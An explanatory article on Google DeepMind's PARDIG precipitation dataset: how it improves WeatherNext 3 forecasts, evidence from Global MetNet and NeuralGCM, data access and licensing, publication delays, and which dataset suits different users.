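Suppose a place is equally likely to get 0 or 8 mm of precipitation. An ensemble of four forecasts, 0, 0, 8 and 8 mm, is on average 4 mm from either outcome. Its members also differ from each other by 4 mm on average, counting every ordered pair and each member with itself. The CRPS subtracts half of that difference from the average distance, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 mm. If all four forecasts are 4 mm, the CRPS is always 4 mm. If all four are 8 mm, it is 0 half the time and 8 mm the other half, which also averages 4 mm. Lower scores are better,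 so the ensemble that includes both outcomes scores best.

WeatherNext 3 also uses a version of the CRPS in training. This avoids the false drizzle that comes from training a network to predict an average, but it doesn't help if the drizzle is in the training data.

### PARDIG compared with other training targets

Shalev and colleagues evaluate the three precipitation outputs of WeatherNext 3 against US radar. For six-hour totals forecast six hours ahead, the PARDIG output has about 15% lower CRPS than the IMERG output and 30% lower than the analysis output. If the analysis output scored 1.00 mm, PARDIG's would score about 0.70 and IMERG's about 0.82. Switching from the analysis output to the IMERG output would therefore give somewhat more than half of PARDIG's improvement.

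*WeatherNext 3* has more tests, which cover all of 2024 and use a model trained on data through 2023. They compare the model with its predecessor, WeatherNext 2, which learned precipitation only from analyses, and with ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

| Reference | Area | CRPS reduction against the baselines, early lead times | PARDIG output compared with IMERG output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG Final, 6-hour totals | Global | Up to 60% | Worse |
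| US radar, 6-hour totals | Contiguous United States | Up to 30% | Better |
| Rain gauges, 24-hour totals | Many countries, unevenly | Up to 10% | Similar |

The 60% figure is the least informative because IMERG is one of the model's training targets, and neither baseline was trained to reproduce it. In *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), Google told users to expect precipitation forecasts up to 50% more accurate when planning a day or more ahead. Google reports the same percentage elsewhere for tests against IMERG, so this claim may be based on those tests. The radar and gauge results are better guides to the improvement people will experience.

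The gauge results are weaker for PARDIG. Daily totals hide timing errors and gauges measure single points, which probably makes it harder to tell the two outputs apart. For six-hour totals in 2024, the PARDIG output did have the better Brier scores against gauges. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if not.)

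#### Longer lead times

The 15% and 30% figures are weak evidence about forecasting, because they apply to the first six hours. WeatherNext 3's forecasts appear about seven hours after their nominal starting time, when those six hours have already passed. For a forecast that starts at 00:00, the model also receives images from 00:00 to 05:00 and estimates the precipitation that fell between 00:00 and 06:00. This is close to the task of PARDIG's own network, so the comparison mainly shows that WeatherNext 3 learned to reproduce a more accurate map.

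Results at longer lead times are more relevant, though less precise. In the 2024 tests, both the PARDIG and IMERG outputs had better Brier scores than WeatherNext 2 and ENS at every lead time, for thresholds of 0.2, 1 and 4 mm in six hours. The improvement was largest near the boundary between rain and no rain, where analyses are particularly poor. Measured against IMERG, their probabilities for 1 mm in six hours were also more reliable through all 15 days than those of the baselines, which were overconfident.

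The team left heavier rain for future work because it had too few events for reliable scores. A threshold of 4 mm in six hours is equivalent to an average of less than 1 mm/h. PARDIG's largest advantage over other maps is at 25 mm in an hour, and these tests don't show whether that advantage carries over into forecasts.

A shorter test used the live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. The PARDIG output had clearly the lowest CRPS against US radar. Against gauges, it was about level with the IMERG output, and both scored much better than AIFS ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble. Six weeks in one summer is a small sample, especially with radar from only one country, but the results follow the same pattern as those from 2024.

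There is no comparable test against European or Japanese radar. The gauges cover other parts of the world, but the published averages don't show the tropics separately, where PARDIG's precipitation maps most outperform IMERG's.

#### What the comparison isolates

The model's three outputs share a network and have the same inputs and starting times, so a larger network or fresher satellite images cannot explain why one output performs better than another.

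However, the training differed between the three targets. The weight on each target's error, which controls how much it influences the model, is 0.75 for PARDIG, 0.543 for IMERG and 0.05 each for the hourly and six-hourly analysis precipitation. The low weight could explain some of the analysis output's 30% disadvantage. The team also had to interpolate IMERG to shift it half a grid step onto the model's grid, which smooths it slightly.

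The design could also hide part of PARDIG's benefit. The outputs share most of the network, so whatever the model learned from PARDIG could have improved the IMERG output too. Training separate models, each with only one precipitation target and the same weight, would give a clearer comparison, but a single copy of WeatherNext 3 takes almost a week to train.

WeatherNext 3 was also trained on a slightly earlier, internal version of PARDIG. Shalev and colleagues say its design and inputs closely resemble those of the released version, so a model trained on the public data should benefit in much the same way. The exact percentages might differ, particularly because the earlier version used microwave data and PARDIG-NRT doesn't.

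#### Artificial patterns

One visible drawback of the PARDIG output is that individual forecasts contain hexagonal patterns, which follow the model's internal mesh and are stronger than in the IMERG output. The patterns arise because training scores each point separately, so the model can do well at every point without producing a realistic map. *WeatherNext 3* attributes the difference between the two outputs to PARDIG's sharper precipitation, which improves scores but makes the patterns easier to see.

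The patterns are still visible in the ensemble mean but less so in the median. They don't seem to distort totals over larger areas. When the team averaged precipitation over larger and larger regions, the model's advantage over ENS did not systematically decline. Anyone who uses a single forecast as a realistic storm, for example to drive a flood model, should check for these patterns first.

### What the satellite images contribute

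*WeatherNext 3* reports no test of the model without the satellite images. It compares forecasts started every hour with forecasts from the same model started only every six hours. The comparison allows for the seven-hour delay and uses hourly IMERG totals as the reference.

At 13:00 UTC, the latest forecast in both versions is the one that started at 06:00. By 18:00, the hourly version has one that started at 11:00, while the latest in the six-hourly version is still from 06:00. The gap grows from zero to five hours over each cycle and averages 2.5. The measured gain is equivalent to two to three hours of lead time, so an hourly-updated forecast for six hours ahead is about as accurate as a six-hourly one for three to four hours ahead. The benefit is greatest at short lead times.

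Between HRES runs, the images are the only new observations that reach the model, so they are probably responsible for most of this gain. The six-hourly version also receives images, but older ones, so the test measures the value of newer images rather than the value of images in general. WeatherNext 3 improved on WeatherNext 2 particularly strongly in forecasting humidity in the middle and upper atmosphere, which is consistent with the water vapour channels being useful. This is only weak evidence, because WeatherNext 3 is also larger and has more training data.

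#### The earlier nowcasting system

Global MetNet, the *nowcasting* (short-range forecasting) model for which Agrawal and colleagues built the mosaic, provides a more direct test. It forecasts precipitation up to 12 hours ahead in 15-minute steps. Its inputs include three mosaic frames, taken 30 minutes apart, and the latest HRES analysis and forecast. Its main training target is CORRA, as for PARDIG, with ground radar and IMERG Final as additional targets. The model runs in under a minute, and Google Search uses it.

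Agrawal and colleagues tested the model on data from June 2023 to May 2024. Measured against CORRA worldwide, its CSI for the first hour was about 0.18 higher than that of HRES at 0.2 mm/h, and it stayed ahead at all precipitation rates and lead times. Measured against US radar, it also beat HRRR, NOAA's 3 km model for the United States, even without radar as an input.

Global MetNet's lead over HRES comes partly from speed. HRES takes about six hours to appear, so its best available forecast for the next hour is a seven-hour forecast. Agrawal and colleagues also chose Global MetNet's probability thresholds to maximise the CSI, a benefit unavailable to raw HRES forecasts. These thresholds make the model predict too much heavy rain. For Cyclone Remal in May 2024, it captured the intense rain that HRES missed but also predicted rain in the gaps between the rain bands.

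The team trained a second network of the same design on HRES data alone, with CORRA as the target, to provide a fairer baseline. It did better than raw HRES, which suggests learning from GPM measurements corrects some of the physical model's errors. The full model did better still, so the other inputs also help. At 0.2 mm/h, its advantage over this baseline shrank as the forecast time approached 12 hours.

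The team then removed inputs one at a time:

| Input removed | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Satellite mosaic | Largest loss for current precipitation (CSI down 0.03 to 0.05), little effect later |
| HRES data | Little effect at first, larger loss beyond 6 hours (CSI down about 0.08 at 2.4 mm/h) |
| IMERG Early | No noticeable effect |

The images show where storms are now, but storms grow, move and die out within hours, and after that the large-scale state of the atmosphere matters more. IMERG Early is 5 to 6 hours old when it arrives, and newer images have made it redundant by then. Live images will probably also help WeatherNext 3 most on the first day, while a better training target can correct systematic errors at any lead time.

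### NeuralGCM

NeuralGCM, another Google model, also learned precipitation from observations instead of analyses. It combines a conventional solver for large-scale air motion with a neural network for small-scale processes such as clouds. The version Yuval describes learned precipitation from NASA's satellite-based data for 2001 to 2018.

They tested the model on forecasts from 2020, a year outside the training data. At its coarse resolution of 280 km, it beat ECMWF's physics-based model on most measures of precipitation for all 15 days of the forecast. In simulations of many years, it also produced more realistic extremes and a more accurate time for the daily rainfall peak, which climate models tend to place several hours too early. Its average error over land from 2002 to 2014 was 0.3 mm a day, less than half that of leading climate models.

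These results, from a model of quite different design, support training on observations. They don't show whether PARDIG is a better training target than IMERG. The tests used IMERG as the reference, which favours a model trained on NASA's satellite data, and the long simulations cover years within the training period.

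## How can the data be obtained, and which version suits which use?

PARDIG is available on Google Cloud Storage, an online file storage service, and on Earth Engine, which runs calculations on Google's servers. On Cloud Storage, the pardig_1 bucket has separate folders for PARDIG-NRT and PARDIG-LR. The PARDIG-NRT folder contains both the archive since 2016 and the live stream. Shalev and colleagues list only the historical archives for Earth Engine, so Cloud Storage is the better choice for anyone who needs the newest maps.

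SatWeave is also on Google Cloud. Google's product page for *WeatherNext 3* lists an archive and a near-real-time stream for both datasets, and describes the mosaic as combining data from five satellites.

Earth Engine suits people who want a small result from a large amount of data, such as the monthly precipitation over one river basin, because only the result has to leave Google's servers. Google's *WeatherNext forecasts on Earth Engine* recommends the platform for combining forecasts with satellite imagery, land cover and custom boundaries, and PARDIG's maps can be combined with the same kinds of data. Earth Engine is free for academic and research use, according to Google, and businesses can use it too.

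Cloud Storage is better for training a neural network or copying the data in bulk. One year of PARDIG-NRT has about 227 billion values, or roughly 900 GB at four bytes each. Compression should shrink this considerably, because most of the values are zero. Google bills users for network charges when they download its full WeatherNext 3 forecasts, unless their computing runs in the same cloud region. PARDIG's bucket may have the same rule, so it is worth checking before a large download.

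### Two layouts for the same data

The files on Cloud Storage are in Zarr, an open format that splits a large array of numbers into compressed chunks. A program can read some chunks without downloading the rest. For example, a request for a single date reads only the chunks for that date, according to *zarr and geozarr*, DHIS2's documentation for a climate data service.

A program has to read a whole chunk even if it needs only one value, so the shape of the chunks affects how much data it reads. Suppose a hydrologist wants 20 years of PARDIG-LR at one point. That is about 700,000 values, or 2.8 MB at four bytes each. If each chunk contains one global map, the program has to read all 700,000 maps, which come to about 18 TB before compression. If each chunk instead contains one year of data for a block of 10 by 10 points, the program reads 20 chunks, or about 280 MB.

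The second layout is just as bad for maps. Extracting a single 26 MB global map would require reading one chunk from each of 64,800 blocks, about 900 GB in total. Google DeepMind therefore provides PARDIG in both layouts, one for maps and one for time series. The chunk sizes here are illustrative, but the wrong layout will make a job far slower whatever the exact sizes are.

### What "open" covers

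Both PARDIG datasets have a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0). Anyone may copy, change and republish the data, including for profit, as long as they credit the source and indicate any changes. PARDIG draws on ECMWF's data, which carry the same licence, and the paper includes a notice crediting ECMWF. People who redistribute PARDIG would be wise to keep that notice.

SatWeave's licence is less clear. Shalev and colleagues don't give one, and Google's product page says only that the company is openly sharing both datasets. Google's general terms for WeatherNext data, which predate the release, put data at least an hour old under CC BY 4.0 and newer data under separate terms. If those terms cover SatWeave, nearly all of it is under CC BY 4.0, because each frame is about an hour old when it is ready. Anyone republishing the images should first check the terms in SatWeave's own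 guide.

The release appears to include the data but not the neural network that produces PARDIG. The paper's data statement lists no code or trained weights. Google has released both for some of its forecasting models, but its list of open models in August 2026 contained only WeatherNext 2, WeatherNext Gen and WeatherNext Graph.

Without the weights, outside researchers can't produce maps at a finer spacing, test the effect of removing an input or continue the record if Google stops. The paper describes the architecture, training settings and probability thresholds in enough detail for them to train a similar network, but that network would not produce identical maps.

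PARDIG's licence allows people to train rival forecasting models on the data, but Google's terms for WeatherNext models on its cloud forbid customers from using the forecasts to develop a competing product.

### Why the newest map is hours old

For each hour, PARDIG-NRT needs weather fields for up to one hour later and satellite images from up to 90 minutes later. The images arrive steadily, but the weather fields arrive in batches because ECMWF starts a new HRES forecast only every six hours and each one takes about six hours to become available.

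The 06:00 UTC forecast, for example, arrives at about 12:00. PARDIG uses the forecast's fields for 06:00 to 11:00. Together with fields from the previous forecast, these are enough for the six network runs centred on 05:00 to 10:00. The run centred on 11:00 also needs the field for 12:00, which comes from the next forecast.

Each run produces four maps, so 24 maps, covering 04:45 to 10:30, become available when one forecast arrives. By then the first map is more than seven hours old and the last is about two hours old. The 10:45 map comes with the next batch, shortly after 18:00.

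Shalev and colleagues measured the delay for all 96 maps of 7 November 2026. It ranged from 2.2 to 7.6 hours, with a mean of 4.9. One run that day was late because the satellite mosaic took longer than usual. The calculation is a small part of the delay, since a run takes about ten minutes from start to publication.

These figures give the age of each map when it is released, but the newest map keeps ageing until the next batch. Just before 18:00, the latest map is still the one for 10:30.

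Google could shorten the wait by using HRES fields from further into the previous forecast, up to 12 hours ahead, with some loss of accuracy. It would still have to wait for the later satellite images before producing each map. If the last image takes an hour to arrive and the run takes ten minutes, the maps would appear after about 2.2 to 2.9 hours.

Even that is too slow for flash-flood warnings. Flash floods usually develop within six hours of the rain that causes them, and often much faster, so the water may have risen before the storm appears in PARDIG. The paper also states that its estimates are not official warnings.

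The live stream also depends on ECMWF and the American, European and Japanese satellite agencies, so a delay at any of them can hold up the maps. Google offers PARDIG "as-is", and its catalogue entry for Oya, the earlier dataset from Brempong and colleagues, includes no commitment to future updates. An emergency service that relies on PARDIG every day should have a fallback, such as IMERG Early.

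### Choosing a dataset

| User | Start with | Period | When to use something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood modeller | PARDIG-NRT, or PARDIG-LR for a longer record | NRT from 2018, LR from 2008 | Local radar for small catchments; IMERG Final or MSWEP-GC for snowy mountains |
| Climate researcher studying trends | IMERG Final or ERA5 | IMERG from 2001, ERA5 for longer records | PARDIG-LR from 2008 as a second opinion |
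| Developer of a forecasting model | PARDIG-NRT and SatWeave | From 2018 | Radar for a regional model |
| Person monitoring storms today | Local radar and official warnings | Now | PARDIG-NRT for rain that fell earlier in the day, where there is no radar |

#### A flood modeller

A flood model turns precipitation into river flow, and modellers adjust it until it reproduces past flows. Hourly or 15-minute data matter most in catchments that respond to rain within a day, and this is where PARDIG has its clearest lead over other global products, especially in the tropics. PARDIG-NRT from 2018 onward is the best starting point, because the satellite images over the Americas were poorer before then.

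A record of six to eight years may contain few large floods. Shalev and colleagues say users can get a longer record by combining PARDIG-LR data from 2008 onward with PARDIG-NRT. They base this on the close agreement between the two versions' global distributions, but the versions may still differ in a single river basin. Over land near the equator, PARDIG-LR is roughly 10% drier than PARDIG-NRT.

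The two versions overlap from 2016 to 2023, so a modeller can compare them over the basin. If PARDIG-LR averages 1,350 mm a year there and PARDIG-NRT 1,500 mm, multiplying the PARDIG-LR data by 1.11 removes the jump in the average. It also raises every peak by 11%, which may not be right, so the modeller should compare the wettest hours separately.

The most important check is to compare seasonal totals with any gauges in or near the basin, because a small percentage error in precipitation can cause a much larger one in river flow. Suppose 1,000 mm falls in a year, 600 mm evaporates and 400 mm reaches the river. If the map shows 10% too little precipitation and evaporation stays the same, the estimated flow is 300 mm, which is 25% too low.

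This check is essential in cold or mountainous basins because PARDIG handles snow poorly. IMERG Final or MSWEP-GC may be safer there, since both include gauge data. MSWEP-GC also suits daily models of large European rivers, because it matches or slightly outperforms PARDIG-NRT for most moderate and heavy daily totals in Europe. For a catchment of 100 km², which is smaller than one PARDIG grid cell at the equator, gauge-adjusted local radar is better wherever it exists.

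#### A climate researcher studying trends

PARDIG is a poor first choice for studying trends. PARDIG-LR's averages are too low before 2008, which leaves 16 usable years, from 2008 to 2023. That is a very short record given how much precipitation varies naturally from year to year.

If annual precipitation varies independently around a straight line with a standard deviation *σ*, the standard error of a trend fitted over *n* years is

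$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

If precipitation in a region typically varies by 15% from year to year, a trend estimated over 16 years has a standard error of about 8% per decade, so the trend would have to be around 16% per decade to stand out clearly. The standard error falls to 4.4% per decade over the 24 years from 2001 to 2024, and to 1.6% over 47 years.

IMERG and ERA5 are therefore better for this purpose. Both had stable annual averages in the long-term test by Shalev and colleagues, unlike MSWEP-GC. IMERG users should test for a break before joining version 7 to version 8, and ERA5 users should compare regional trends with long gauge records, since changes in the observations can create false trends. Over land, GPCC's gauge record is much longer than any satellite record.

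Researchers can still use PARDIG-LR to check findings from other datasets for 2008 onward. For example, if heavy rain has become more frequent in IMERG, they could see whether PARDIG-LR shows the same change. However, the published stability test covers only annual averages, which can stay stable even if heavy rain increases and light rain decreases. Anyone using PARDIG for extremes should first test it against a long radar or gauge record.

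PARDIG is better suited to climate questions that don't need a long trend, such as the time of day when rain falls or how quickly storms grow.

#### Someone training a forecasting model

The best-supported choice is to use PARDIG-NRT as a training target and SatWeave as an input, as WeatherNext 3 does with its own versions of these datasets. A model trained on data from 2018 to 2023 can be tested on later years. Using hourly frames throughout is simplest because the public mosaic becomes hourly in 2026.

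The main danger is giving a forecasting model information from the future. PARDIG's map for 12:30 comes from a network run that uses satellite images up to 13:30. If a developer uses this map as an input to predict precipitation at 13:30, the map may already contain some of the answer. The model will score well in tests and then do worse in live use, when the 12:30 map isn't available until hours later. Inputs should include only maps that would have been published by the time the forecast starts.

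Tests should use radar and gauges as the reference, as well as PARDIG, which favours a model trained on it.

Adding IMERG Final as a second target, as in WeatherNext 3, is reasonable and might help most with winter precipitation in mountains. For a regional model in a country with good radar coverage, the radar data are a better target because they are more detailed.

#### Someone monitoring storms today

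National radar and official warnings take priority over PARDIG-NRT wherever they exist. PARDIG-NRT is most useful in places without radar, for finding out where heavy rain has already fallen. For example, a relief agency could use the morning's maps that afternoon to decide which districts to contact first.

| Source | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| National weather radar | Minutes |
| SatWeave | About 1 hour |
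| MSWEP's first estimate | About 2 hours |
| IMERG Early | About 4 hours |
| PARDIG-NRT | 2 to 8 hours |

IMERG Early is less accurate than PARDIG-NRT but often appears sooner. If PARDIG's delays are spread evenly between 2.2 and 7.6 hours, IMERG Early is faster for about two thirds of the maps. It makes sense to look at IMERG Early first and replace it with PARDIG-NRT when the next batch arrives. MSWEP's first estimate is faster than both but much less accurate.

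The time on the map is worth checking because PARDIG's times are in UTC, and a map from before the storm arrived will show no rain.

For precipitation over the next few hours, a forecast is more useful than any of these maps. Global MetNet, which Agrawal and colleagues designed partly for regions without radar, produces short-range forecasts for this purpose. WeatherNext 3 forecasts 15 days ahead in its four main runs each day and 48 hours ahead in its other hourly runs. Its variables include an "experimental satellite-radar" precipitation total, which is probably the output trained on PARDIG. Comparing it with PARDIG's maps requires converting units, because Google gives the forecast totals in metres and PARDIG's rates in millimetres per hour, so a forecast value of 0.012 means 12 mm in the hour.
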